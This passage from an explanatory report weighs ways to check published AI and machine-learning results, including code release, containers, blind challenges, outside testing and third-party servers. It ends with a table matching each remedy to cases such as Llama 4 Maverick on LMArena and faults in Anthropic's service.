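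Hicsonmez and colleagues partly anticipate this, warning that the rating does not certify the training procedure. A log of the learning rate would also have revealed at least one of PPO's unreported techniques. The proposal still seems worthwhile as an addition to code release, because it catches scoring errors with little effort. But it is a poor substitute for code when the aim is to learn why a method works.

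### Testing by outsiders

Instead of working from the paper, outsiders can test the system directly on a public benchmark, where everyone works on the same problems under the same scoring rule. The 2026 chip-placement contest published its cost function and weights in advance, so entrants had no reason to argue about them afterwards. But public problems can end up in training data, and a benchmark can be wrong, as the errors in CORE-Bench show.

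In a blind challenge, the organisers keep the answers secret until entrants have submitted theirs. This prevents entrants from training on the answers, but it doesn't show how they got their scores. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, some image-segmentation researchers climb a leaderboard with hidden answers by using processing that their papers barely mention, then present a plain version of the method on a public dataset. The plain version is fully reproducible, and readers may assume that it also produced the leaderboard score.

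Blind judging of finished work has a similar limit. Google still chose the blocks and the rivals in its blind ranking of chip layouts, so the result would have been more convincing if someone outside Google had organised it.

Testers of a closed system depend on the developer for access, as ARC Prize did with o3, and the developer usually decides what they may see.

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a more independent arrangement, in which authors upload their code, data and models to a secure server run by a third party. The server would rerun the experiment, and an AI auditor would look for tricks such as stored answers. This could allow a closed system to be checked without being published, but the researchers think hosting and securing the server would be too expensive and complex for the near future.

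A single outside test can't detect later changes to a service. To catch the 2025 faults in Anthropic's service, testers would have had to send the same questions every day through several suppliers. Moonshot's comparison of suppliers and the statistical tests of model identity are better suited to detecting such changes, but someone has to keep paying for them.

### Which remedy catches which mismatch?

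The table applies each remedy to one example of each mismatch: the chip placer's weights, Google's cost program, the starting positions missing from the *Nature* paper, Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, and Anthropic's server faults. Most entries are judgements about what would have happened, though outsiders did reconstruct the cost program and LMArena did test the released Maverick.

| Remedy | Weights | Binary | Omitted step | Test variant | Drift in service |
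|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | No | No | Perhaps, if it prompted the authors | No | No |
| Review of released code | Yes | Shows only that a part is closed | Yes | No | No |
| Container with settings and logs | Yes, if made from the experimental system | Preserves the version but not the source code | Preserves the step but doesn't explain it | No | No |
| ReproBridge guide | Yes | No | Probably | No | No |
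| AI agent rerunning the code | Probably | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Checked logs and scores | Perhaps, if the log lists them | No | No | Partly, because the published answers had an unusual style | No |
| Outside tests | No | Yes, for its behaviour | No | Yes | Only with frequent repeats |
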